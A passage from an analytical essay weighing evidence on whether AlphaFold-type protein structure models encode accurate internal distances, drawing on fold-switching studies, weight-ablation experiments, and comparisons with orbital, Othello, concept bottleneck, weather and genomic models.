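A success rate of 35% from more than 280,000 predictions is poor, but by itself it doesn't show that the network recalled the contacts. AlphaFold2's designers trained it to produce one structure per protein, so a network that inferred contacts perfectly might still output the fold with the stronger evidence. The comparison with the alignments is more revealing, because it shows that the input contained information the network did not use to produce the second structure. Another method had found correlated mutations specific to each fold in 56 of the proteins, and AlphaFold2 missed one of the folds in 35 of those.

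Chakravarty and colleagues also tested the idea that AlphaFold2 has learned an energy function. For proteins whose more stable fold is known, AlphaFold2 predicted that fold more accurately and confidently only half of the time, no better than chance. Its confidence scores also tended to be higher for wrong structures. Nearly 70% of the most confident AF-cluster predictions matched neither experimental fold, compared with about 30% of all AF-cluster predictions. A network with a good energy function should do better on both tests, although the confidence scores might poorly reflect whatever energy the network has learned.

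AlphaFold produced both folds for only one of seven fold switchers from outside the training data. Chakravarty and colleagues link this to memorisation, but seven proteins are too few to show that the success rate fell. If the true rate were still 35%, AlphaFold would succeed on at most one of the seven about 24% of the time.

Runs in which the alignment cannot be the source of the contacts give better evidence of recall. Lee and Porter report that AlphaFold2 produced several alternative folds from a single sequence in one pass, with no correlated mutations available. They also report that AlphaFold2 predicts a mixture of helices and strands for the protein Sa1 V90T when given its full alignment, but three helices when the alignment contains just one relative, which itself folds into three helices. Two sequences are not enough to estimate correlations, so the relative must have triggered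 something the network had already learned.

### The dispute over AF-cluster

Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue that small groups of similar sequences do contain the correlations for the second fold. Their evidence includes 12 of 345 groups from which AlphaFold2 predicted a correct form of RfaH or Mad2, another fold switcher, at least half of the time. When they shuffled the alignment columns, which removes correlations but keeps the amino acids at each position, AlphaFold2 succeeded less often.

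Lee and Porter reply that AlphaFold2 can predict the second fold only if that fold was in its training set. They rely on CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without the alternative structures. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative structures correctly, but mainly those that differ modestly from the structure in its training set and share most of its contacts. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested CFold on eight fold switchers from six families. According to Lee and Porter, CFold systematically failed to find the folds left out of its training. Lee and Porter then ran CFold on the 12 disputed groups, and none of the 1,200 resulting structures matched experiment.

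The retraining experiment is persuasive because it changes the training data but keeps the architecture. It shows that training on a fold matters a great deal for predicting that fold from a small group of sequences. It doesn't show that AlphaFold2 ignores correlations, since the network might need both weak correlations and a familiar fold. The shuffling result is also ambiguous, because shuffling turns each relative into a mixture of several proteins, which would make predictions worse whether the network recognises families or uses correlations.

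Lee and Porter take CFold's predictions of the active form of RfaH and the closed form of Mad2 from full alignments as a sign that robust inference from correlations is possible. But the retraining excluded only alternative structures, so if the predicted forms were in the training data, CFold could have recalled them too. A cleaner experiment would remove every structure of a fold, including those of distant relatives, and test whether the retrained network finds the fold's contacts from a deep alignment.

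Porter co-wrote the Chakravarty and Schafer studies and the 2026 review, so these results are not independent. Wayment-Steele also co-wrote the ESM-2 study, which rejects the idea that the model learned physics. The two camps agree that neither kind of model has fully learned the physics of folding, but disagree about how much AlphaFold2 extracts from its alignment.

### Altered binding sites and newer models

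AlphaFold 3 and similar systems also predict where small molecules (ligands) bind to a protein. Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the amino acids of binding sites so that the ligand should no longer bind. According to Lee and Porter, the systems still placed it in the same location, with confidence, whatever the sequence. Such a system has to put the ligand somewhere, so its confidence is stronger evidence against it than the placement. The confidence indicates that the prediction is based on overall resemblance to a known complex instead of the interactions that hold the ligand in place.

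Comparable cases occur naturally within a single protein. The contact map of pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune signalling protein, differs substantially from that of the mature form. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 both predict the mature protein's structure for the precursor, and that structure was in the training data. Lee and Porter could not obtain the precursor's correct structure with any AlphaFold-based sampling method.

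They also describe recent work that traces such errors to the trunk. In some fold switchers, patterns of only one to three amino acids, identifiable from AlphaFold2's weights, determine which structure AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 predict, and mutating those positions switches the prediction. Real proteins can also change fold after very few mutations, so this sensitivity is not wrong in itself, but the predicted switches don't always match experiment.

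Changing the architecture has not solved the problem so far. SimpleFold, a generative model from Apple that uses no alignment, failed to predict the alternative folds of Mad2 and of KaiB, a bacterial circadian clock protein. Lee and Porter note that SimpleFold's benchmarks scored whole proteins, which can hide an error in the region that switches folds. *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025) reports that diffusion-based models and ESMFold also do not consistently capture both folds.

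Changing how the model is trained may be more promising. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) argues that models trained only on structures can succeed by memorising features that do not generalise. Its model builds a representation from strictly local features and is also trained to predict physical energy. Without the energy task, the representation did not perform well at both reconstructing the overall fold and other tasks, such as predicting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. This suggests that energy supervision organises a representation usefully, but it does not show how the model would handle altered binding sites or unfamiliar fold switchers.

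### Weakening the Evoformer's weights

Mehta offers evidence that AlphaFold2 has nevertheless learned something about stability. Instead of changing the input, Mehta changes the weights of the first d Evoformer blocks, replacing each weight array W by

W′ = λ · G_σ(W),

where G_σ slightly blurs the array and λ shrinks it. At the main setting λ is 0.75, and shrinking accounts for more than 99% of the change. The structure module keeps its original weights. The question is which contacts disappear first as more blocks weaken.

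The test protein is ubiquitin, a 76-residue protein whose folding is well studied. At the main setting, its predicted structure stays close to the crystal structure with up to 20 weakened blocks, apart from an unexplained collapse at three and a smaller disturbance at one. It then deteriorates rapidly. Mehta sorted the contacts (alpha carbons within 12 Å, at least three positions apart) into three groups:

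- the folding nucleus, formed by the first two strands and the main helix;
- the boundary contacts, which link the helix and second strand to a later loop region;
- the contacts of the last strand with the other strands.

Of 192 combinations of blur and shrinkage, 84 broke all three groups, but not all at once. The boundary contacts broke first in all 84. The nucleus outlasted both other groups in 67 and tied with the last strand's contacts in the other 17. Experiments find the same order of stability when chemicals unfold ubiquitin. This is not the order in which the contacts form during folding, and Mehta does not claim that the network simulates folding.

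Random changes of the same size broke the protein chain in 80% of runs, compared with 18% for Mehta's method, and their effect depended heavily on the random draw. In all five versions of AlphaFold2 that DeepMind released, the fold collapsed after 24 to 26 blocks were weakened, so the response is reproducible across different sets of weights.

The agreement with experiment in all 84 results is much weaker evidence than 84 independent matches would be, because the results come from one protein and closely related settings. They amount to roughly one observation of the order in which the groups of contacts break. Three groups can break in six orders, so if all six were equally likely, the order would match by chance one time in six. Part of the order could also arise because nearby contacts are easier to predict. The nucleus consists of neighbouring parts of the chain, so a weakened network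 might keep its contacts longest for that reason alone. That would not explain why the last strand's contacts, which span much of the chain, outlast the boundary contacts.

Memorisation could also explain the encoded contacts. Mehta argues that a damaged lookup table would return wrong entries or nonsense, not lose structure in an orderly way. But a neural network can spread a memory over many weights, so damage could make it fade gradually. Mehta accepts that the data do not rule out memorisation, since ubiquitin is among the most heavily represented proteins in the Protein Data Bank.

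KaiB shows another limit of the method. AlphaFold2 normally predicts one of its two folds, and weakening the weights caused a loss of structure but never produced the other fold. Mehta infers that AlphaFold2's encoding for KaiB may lack the second fold, at least within the range of settings tested. But Lee and Porter write that AlphaFold-based methods can predict KaiB's alternative fold. If changing the alignment can elicit that fold from the same network, failing to find it by weakening the weights is weak evidence that the network hasn't stored it.

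The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so another group should reproduce it. Testing additional proteins is more important. If the contact groups were fixed in advance, and the right order of three groups appeared in four unrelated proteins, chance would be an unlikely explanation (1 in 1,296 on the same assumption). Some of those proteins should have no relatives in the training data, and a control should compare the order with one based only on separation along the chain. The experiments should also use full alignments. Mehta cut them to 64 sequences to make the weights matter more, which reduced the evidence from which AlphaFold2 would normally infer contacts.

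Mutations would provide the sharpest test of recall. If a mutation makes one group of contacts less stable than another in the laboratory, a network that has learned an energy function should lose the contacts in the new order of stability, while a network that recalls ubiquitin's fold should still lose them in the original order.

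## How often accurate outputs come with inaccurate internals in other models

The no miracles argument works only if systems with inaccurate internals rarely succeed. AlphaFold-type models can't be used to estimate how often such systems succeed, because there are only a few and they share most of their design and training data. But researchers have examined both outputs and internals in other kinds of model, including networks that predict planetary orbits, image classifiers that must compute named intermediate quantities, and models of the weather and the genome.

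### A planetary model without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary orbits because physicists already know the correct theory. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its R² on held-out orbits was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of that from repeating the planet's last position.

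In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position follows from a short list of quantities called the state: the masses of the bodies, their relative positions and their relative velocities. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network could predict orbits by working out the state and applying this law, or in some other way.

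Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns new tasks, because an ordinary probe cannot show which quantities it relies on. In their method, the inductive-bias probe, they train the network a little further on a small dataset whose answers depend only on the state, then examine its answers on new inputs. Many functions fit a small dataset, so how the network generalises indicates which inputs it treats as alike.

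The simplest version has a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers. The researchers give each state a random answer, train the network on 100 examples, and repeat this with 100 different datasets. Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in the same state ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in different states ),

where m(x) is the retrained network's answer for input x. Both scores are needed, because a network that gave the same answer to everything would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB.

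For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the answers were linear functions of the state. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as input. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also retrained the network to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, including

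F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five laws did not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions, so neither the data nor the search caused the errors.

The network had little chance to learn planetary masses from orbits, though, because a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass. This made force, which is proportional to the planet's mass, hard to predict. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points of every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths around their common centre depend on both masses. They recovered the law F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

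More generally, retraining shows what a network can easily reuse, which may differ from what it computes when it predicts an orbit. The original computation could be accurate but hard to adapt to a new task.

### Boards with the right legal moves

Another case in the same study shows more clearly what the networks left out. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, without showing them the board. The transformer's top predicted next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

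A network retrained to write out the board often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The inductive-bias scores showed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards that allow different moves but only 0.46 for pairs that allow the same moves. The transformer tended to treat boards as the same when its training had given it little reason to distinguish them.

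Training the model to predict legal moves thus produced a representation that was accurate about legal moves but unreliable about the rest of the board. Whether such internals count as accurate depends on which quantity one checks.

### Newton, Kepler and the length of the input

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbital network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial vector, so neighbouring bins started out unrelated. After training, a linear probe recovered each coordinate from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of positions cannot compute distances, let alone a force that depends on distance squared. But the probe read only the network's input vectors. The network's predictions are far more precise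 than an R² of 0.86 would allow, so it must also represent positions in some other form.

They then trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to stop small errors from accumulating. The orbits were simpler than in the original study because the star stayed at the centre and always had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined the gravitational pull. The researchers varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed its activations for the force and the parameters of the elliptical orbit.

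| Positions the network could use | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly, as one would expect if it calculated motion step by step. The network given 100 made better predictions, but it encoded the shape of the orbit, as if it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses.

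These two networks are a real counterpart to the two-model argument, although their outputs are not identical. But the Keplerian network is a poor example of inaccurate internals. A lone planet does follow an ellipse, so a network that encodes the right ellipse represents something true about the orbit. It represents the cause of the motion less clearly, but Rowbottom and colleagues could still count it as a success for their view, which does not require a system to represent the underlying mechanism.

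### A map that its outputs concealed

The original conclusion about the orbital network was based on its behaviour after retraining, but a network's behaviour can make its internals look less accurate than they are. In 2024, Vafa and other co-authors trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was badly wrong. They concluded that the transformer was far from recovering the real map.

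Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analysed that network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network also encoded the streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the correct one among more than 4,500 intersections. Changing the network's encoded position also changed its next move accordingly, so the network was using the map.

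The network made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of its position. When a long journey still had far to go, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened and the representations of other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the network made far fewer illegal turns.

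This analysis covers only the taxi network, so the orbital network may be as poor as it looks. But it means that bad behaviour on an unusual test isn't enough to show that a network has inaccurate internals, so researchers who estimate how common such networks are need to look inside them.

### Named concepts and leaked information

The orbital network had no designated place for the force, whereas AlphaFold2's designers trained its pair representation to predict distances. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, also have a designated place for each concept. The first stage turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings". The second stage, usually a simple linear formula, uses those scores to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. In the standard version, training penalises errors in both the concept scores and the label.

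A concept-based model can predict labels accurately even when its concepts are inaccurate. It computes the label only from its concept scores, but those scores often carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates leakage with a task that has two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if either concept is present.

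Suppose that the first concept is absent. Its score should be low whether or not the second concept is present. But training could set the score to 0.1 when the second concept is also absent and 0.3 when it is present. Both scores are correct if any score below 0.5 counts as "absent". The second stage could still use the difference between them to get the answer right, even if the second concept's own score were useless.

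Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the general definition. Let I(A; B) be the mutual information between two quantities, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it and Y the label, then leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

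In the first case, the representation contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In the second, it contains more information about another concept.

Leakage makes concept accuracy and label accuracy partly independent. Espinosa Zarlenga cites two 2021 studies that established this. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a model can score concepts accurately without relying only on the relevant parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the second stage can use information hidden in continuous concept scores.

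### Correct labels from poor concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured the accuracy of both outputs and internals on three tasks: detecting a particular object in computer-generated scenes, classifying celebrity photographs as male or female, and identifying 200 species of bird. They compared a standard concept bottleneck model, trained on human concept labels, with models whose concept labels came from AI systems trained on images and text.

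The table shows the standard model and one of the others, the label-free model. The F1 score combines precision and recall for the final label, and a perfect score is 1. Concept AUC is the AUROC for the concept scores, averaged over concepts.

| Task | Standard: label F1 | Standard: concept AUC | Label-free: label F1 | Label-free: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
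| Celebrity photographs | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Bird species | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The label-free model's final answers are about as good as the standard model's, but its concept scores are much worse. An AUROC below 0.5 is normally worse than guessing, so either many scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent, or the averages use an unusual scale. If the scores are reversed in this way, the second stage could compensate by giving them negative weights. In either case, someone who took the scores at face value would be badly misled about the image.

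These results give a rough estimate of how often models with poor concepts succeed. Debole and colleagues tested four models with AI-generated concept labels on all three tasks, for twelve results in total. Eleven had a concept AUC of 0.51 or less, and in seven of those, the label F1 was no more than 0.05 below the standard model's. If that counts as success, models with inaccurate internals succeeded 64% of the time, compared with the 10% that Rowbottom and colleagues assumed in their worked example.

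The count is weak evidence about scientific AI in general, because the researchers chose these models on the suspicion that their concepts were inaccurate, the threshold for success is arbitrary, and four of the seven successes come from the celebrity task, which a network could probably solve in many ways. But it does show that success need not be rare when a model's internals are inaccurate, even if the model has to compute its output from its named quantities.

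The label-free model's concepts were inaccurate at least partly because it was trained on inaccurate labels. CLIP supplied those labels, and they agreed poorly with the correct ones. On the computer-generated scenes, CLIP's average precision was 0.32 and its recall 0.30. This matters for AlphaFold2 because most of the distances in its distogram loss also came from another model, though that model was trained on experimental structures and its predictions were filtered for confidence.

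### Accurate concepts that do not explain the answer

Leakage can also occur when the concepts are accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds using 22 concepts, too few to distinguish all the species. One model could use only those concepts, while another also had 500 unnamed numbers in its bottleneck.

The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%, but the first identified 47.6% of birds correctly and the second 73.3%. The difference must come from information outside the named concepts. Someone who checked only the second model's concepts would find them accurate and might wrongly conclude that they explained its success.

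Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be harmless if the second stage still uses the named concepts properly. A common test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether the label improves. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this replacement can make a leaky model less accurate, because the true values overwrite the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga's model improved when given true concepts, because its training penalized wrong labels after such replacements. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species were also among the top five in the model without leakage. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were.

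AlphaFold2 resembles the model with unnamed numbers, because its pair vectors can carry much besides distances. Its training has no equivalent of the penalty, because it never replaces the encoded distances with true ones and then requires the model to produce a correct structure from them.

### Weather and genomes

GraphCast, the weather model that Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use as their example, is the clearest positive case among scientific systems. According to *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), modern neural weather models match or exceed the operational forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, but their internal representations remain poorly understood. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to GraphCast and found a feature for tropical cyclones. Modifying this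 feature changed the forecast in the way physics would predict.

This shows that GraphCast uses the feature, but not how much of GraphCast represents the atmosphere accurately. Researchers pick features they can interpret for such experiments, and a model could represent cyclones well while handling other parts of the atmosphere by methods nobody has identified.

*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) found almost the opposite of the label-free model's pattern. It examines BioReason and BioReason-Pro, which feed a biological model's activations into a language model that answers questions. In BioReason-Pro, the activations come from ESM3, a protein model. The study trained linear probes on these activations, in the form the language model receives, to distinguish proteins of the same family by three functional properties.

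| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations (AUROC) | 0.713 | 0.921 | 0.898 |
| BioReason-Pro's answers (AUROC) | 0.729 | 0.890 | 0.736 |

The activations contain much better information about the third property than the answers do. Shuffling the biological inputs also had a limited effect on performance, so the system apparently makes little use of them.

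BioReason works with DNA and takes its activations from Evo2, a genomic model. Probes on Evo2 did better on 165 disease questions than a predictor that saw only the text. But the advantage came mainly from the 98 questions about one gene, PRNP, on which the probes were right 85.5% of the time and the text-only predictor 70.8%. This is weak evidence that Evo2 encodes disease-related information about genes in general. Evidence about other genomic models is also scarce. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) reports that they fail to learn how the position of regulatory DNA affects its function, and that nobody has systematically applied structural probes to them.

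BioReason-Pro and the taxi network show that accurate internals do not guarantee good outputs, but the no miracles argument depends little on how often systems with accurate internals succeed.

### Modules trained on their own quantity

We can't estimate how often systems with inaccurate internals succeed in general from these examples, because researchers picked the examples for looking interesting or suspicious, and each study defines accuracy differently. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), which discusses attempts to learn science from the internals of predictive models, describes the record as mixed.

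None of the inaccurate models was trained on accurate labels for the internals being tested. Training never penalised the orbital network for a wrong force or the Othello networks for a wrong board, and it compared the label-free model's concepts with poor labels. The standard concept bottleneck models were trained on human concept labels and had concept AUCs between 0.75 and 0.99. They are the closest match to the Evoformer, whose distogram loss directly penalises wrong distances. On this evidence, the Evoformer's distances are much more likely to be accurate than an orbital network's force, at least for proteins like those in the training data.

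This reason to trust the distances comes from how DeepMind trained the Evoformer, not from the no miracles argument. It would apply even if the structure module were poor and the final predictions failed.

Training a network directly on an intermediate quantity may also improve its final output. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbital networks similar to Vafa and colleagues' and added a loss on angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. As with the distogram head, the part of the network that predicts this quantity is not used to produce the final output. Over three training runs, the average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

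The size of the improvement is uncertain because the runs without the extra loss varied enormously, but the improvement appeared in all three matched pairs of runs and in all five pairs of a larger test. The choice of quantity may also matter. A control network trained on a quantity that is not constant had an average error of 2.02, although training on angular momentum did better in only three of the five matched pairs. Christou and colleagues also warn that a more accurate reading of a physical quantity does not automatically improve long-range forecasts.

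None of these models has a module with exactly the same role as the Evoformer. The closest comparison would be between two structure predictors that are identical except that only one was trained with the distogram loss. If the one trained without it predicted structures just as well, but its pair representation contained much less accurate distances, then accurate structure predictions would be weak evidence of accurate internal distances even in protein models.

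Tests on new tasks may reveal differences between models that accuracy on the original task does not show. Vafa and colleagues retrained their Othello networks to answer questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. All the networks already chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but those with better inductive-bias scores tended to do better on the new questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the question and the measure. In language models, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with a causal role in producing an answer predicted most reliably whether it was correct, especially on inputs unlike the training data. For AlphaFold2, this suggests that success on unfamiliar folds would be better evidence of accurate internals than more success on familiar ones.

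## What follows when the representation is systematically wrong

Rowbottom and colleagues expect a systematic error in the Evoformer to spoil AlphaFold2's predictions. How much an error harms the predictions depends on its pattern across residue pairs and on how the structure module has learned to use the numbers it receives.

### Why shared errors do more damage

Suppose that 16 estimates of the same distance have independent errors, each typically 2 Å. Averaging them leaves a typical error of 2/√16 = 0.5 Å. If all 16 estimates are instead 2 Å too long, their average is also 2 Å too long, and so is the average of 16,000 such estimates. With a shared bias b and independent errors of typical size σ, the average of n estimates has a typical error of

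√( b² + σ²/n ),

and adding estimates shrinks only the second term.

Something similar happens when a program fits a structure to distances, because there are far more distances than degrees of freedom. If M distances have independent errors of typical size σ, and the shape has p degrees of freedom, the distances in the best-fitting shape have a typical error of about σ√(p/M). A 100-residue protein has 4,950 distances and 294 degrees of freedom, so errors of 2 Å fall to about 0.5 Å. But if the incorrect distances all match another possible shape, the fit reproduces that shape exactly.

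The shuffling test by Khire and colleagues showed that the errors in OpenFold's decoded distances are related, so a calculation that treats them as independent probably overstates how much error the structure module can average away.

### Three errors in a four-point shape

Suppose four residues, A, B, C and D, are at the corners of a rectangle. AB and CD are 12 Å long, BC and DA are 16 Å, and the diagonals AC and BD are 20 Å. A module passes these six distances to a fixed decoder, which treats every number it receives as a distance in ångströms.

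In the first case, the module makes every distance 10% too long. The decoder then builds a rectangle of 13.2 by 17.6 Å. Its proportions are right, but each residue is 1 Å out of place after the best superposition. The six distances are 1.6 Å too long on average.

If the stretch is replaced with independent random errors, typically 1.6 Å each, the average of the six distances is typically off by only 1.6/√6, or about 0.65 Å, so the overall size is more accurate than before. But opposite sides no longer match, and the six distances may not fit any real shape. Four points have six degrees of freedom, so there are no extra distances to average out the errors. In a 100-residue protein, fitting a structure to the distances would reduce the same errors to about 0.4 Å.

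In the final case, the module encodes one false contact, with A and C 6 Å apart instead of 20 Å, but gets the other five distances right. The decoder can satisfy all six distances exactly by folding the rectangle along the diagonal BD until it is almost shut. The root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a measure of the typical distance between corresponding points after superposition, is about 7.5 Å. The encoded distances don't violate the triangle inequality, so a check for geometric consistency would find no error.

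### A decoder trained with the module

A decoder trained jointly with the module can learn to undo the stretch. If the module multiplies every distance d by s, and the decoder multiplies the result by w, training minimises the average of (w·s·d − d)². This error is smallest when w = 1/s, or about 0.91 for a 10% stretch. The predicted structure is then correct even though every distance the module passes on is 10% too high.

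A module's encoding is wrong only relative to how the next stage uses it. If the Evoformer's pair vectors stretched every distance by a constant factor, it would be odd to call the module inaccurate, since its numbers would be correct in a different unit. The stretch would also not appear in the distogram, because the distogram head trains jointly with the Evoformer and would learn to correct for it.

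Random noise is harder to undo because it differs from case to case, although a decoder can learn to average it out when it has more distances than it needs. The decoder can learn to ignore a false contact only if such contacts recur in recognisable circumstances, for example whenever two particular motifs appear together.

Learned compensation can also fail on new inputs. Suppose the module stretches distances by 10% for every protein in the training data but represents them correctly for an unfamiliar class. The decoder still divides by 1.1, so the rectangle comes out at 10.9 by 14.5 Å, about 9% too small, although the module made no error. If the module stretches the unfamiliar proteins by 30%, the rectangle comes out 18% too large. Tests on familiar proteins would reveal neither problem. AlphaFold-type models have no general protection against an unfamiliar stretch, since scaling the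 pair vectors just before the structure module changes the size of the predicted structure.

### Errors that the next stage does not read

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, show that a module can hold information in a place where changing it has little effect on the predicted structure. They trained linear probes on Boltz-1's single representation to identify residues in helices, strands and coil (neither helix nor strand). They then added each probe's direction to the vectors of 97 proteins not used to train the probes.

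Adding the helix direction at the end of the trunk raised the share of residues in helices by 0.039, compared with a random direction of the same size. The coil direction raised the share in coil by 0.061. The strand probe identified strand residues well, with an F1 score of 0.78, but adding its direction did not raise the share in strands by more than 0.003 at any of 13 layers.

Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that the model predicts strands from the pair representation, because a strand pairs with another strand. In the layers they edited, information passes from the pair representation to the single representation but not back. They did not test this suggestion by editing the pair vectors, but it fits the earlier experiments in which steering encoded distances produced hairpins in Boltz-1. If they are right, a probe could find a systematic error about strands in the single representation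 that never affects the predicted strands.

Removing the helix or coil direction changed the corresponding share by at most 0.004. The model might have used information that remained, since more flexible probes could still recover the labels after a similar removal. The small change therefore doesn't show that losing this information is harmless.

An edit at the first layer raised the helix share by only 0.002, even when it was about as large relative to the vectors as the successful edit at the last layer. Later layers may therefore suppress some early errors, although the experiment does not show how. Edits at the end of the trunk had several times more effect on structures that Boltz-1 predicted with low confidence. Errors in the trunk probably matter most for proteins like these, which most of the probing experiments left out.

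### Four combinations of module and output

*AlphaFold prediction of structural ensembles of disordered proteins* (Brotzakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold2 predicts ubiquitin's structure accurately and that the distances encoded in its distogram agree with those measured in solution. Other evidence for accurate structures covers many more proteins but not their distograms. For example, crystallographers often need a model close to the true structure, usually within about 1.5 Å, to interpret their X-ray data. *AlphaFold two years on* reports a study in which AlphaFold's models served this purpose for 208 of 215 recent structures. The original researchers had solved all 215 by other means, probably because the models available to them had failed.

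For the shortened isoforms and the altered binding sites, the trunk's representation and the predicted structure are probably both wrong. In each case, the predicted structure resembles a familiar protein or complex too closely. To confirm that the error starts in the trunk, researchers would have to read out the distances it encodes for these inputs.

No one appears to have found an AlphaFold-type model that predicts a correct structure when the distances, as its structure module reads them, are wrong. Other networks, such as concept bottleneck models with leakage, can produce correct outputs from wrong intermediate representations. Older folding programs also produced roughly correct structures from contact maps with many contacts missing, although those maps were incomplete rather than misleading.

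The remaining combination is a good module with a poor output, and disordered proteins are the best-studied example.

### Disordered proteins

A disordered protein has no stable shape, so describing it requires an ensemble, a collection of shapes weighted by how often the protein takes each one. AlphaFold2's structure module produces one shape at a time, so it could not describe such a protein correctly even with perfect average distances. Brotzakis and colleagues asked whether the distogram is more accurate than the predicted structure for these proteins.

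They calculated the average distance for each pair of residues from the distogram. They then compared the distribution of these averages with data from small-angle X-ray scattering (SAXS), a technique that measures the spread of distances within molecules in solution. Their measure of disagreement was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(r) log( P(r)/Q(r) ),

where P(r) is the measured share of distances near r and Q(r) is the predicted share. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For 11 highly disordered proteins, D ranged from 0.008 to 0.096, and for ubiquitin it was 0.037. By this measure, AlphaFold2's distances are about as accurate for disordered proteins as for a folded one, although it learned from folded proteins.

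The test is fairly easy to pass, though. The distogram covers distances only up to about 22 Å, and in a disordered chain most pairs of residues within that range are near neighbours along the chain, so their distances depend little on the fold. SAXS does not show which residues lie at which distance. The researchers therefore compared the distances with simulated ensembles of two disordered proteins, amyloid-beta and alpha-synuclein, and again found good agreement.

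To build ensembles, they simulated six copies of each protein at once and penalised differences between AlphaFold2's distances and the average distances over the copies, so no single copy had to match. They discarded residue pairs with more than a 2% probability of lying beyond the distogram's range and pairs with a high predicted aligned error (PAE), which is AlphaFold's estimate of the error in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another residue. The table gives the divergence from SAXS for three proteins with both folded and disordered regions.

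| Protein | Single AlphaFold structure | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| TDP-43 | 0.582 | 0.018 |
| Ataxin-3 | 0.653 | 0.020 |
| Human prion protein | 0.100 | 0.053 |

Some of this improvement comes from the simulation itself. For comparison, Brotzakis and colleagues ran simulations that kept the folded regions in shape but did not use AlphaFold2's distances for the rest. Adding those distances improved the match for four of six partly disordered proteins, including ataxin-3, but made little difference for TDP-43 and the prion protein. TDP-43's large improvement is therefore weak evidence that the distogram is accurate. Ataxin-3 is better evidence that AlphaFold2 encodes correct distances that are not reflected in the single structure it predicts.

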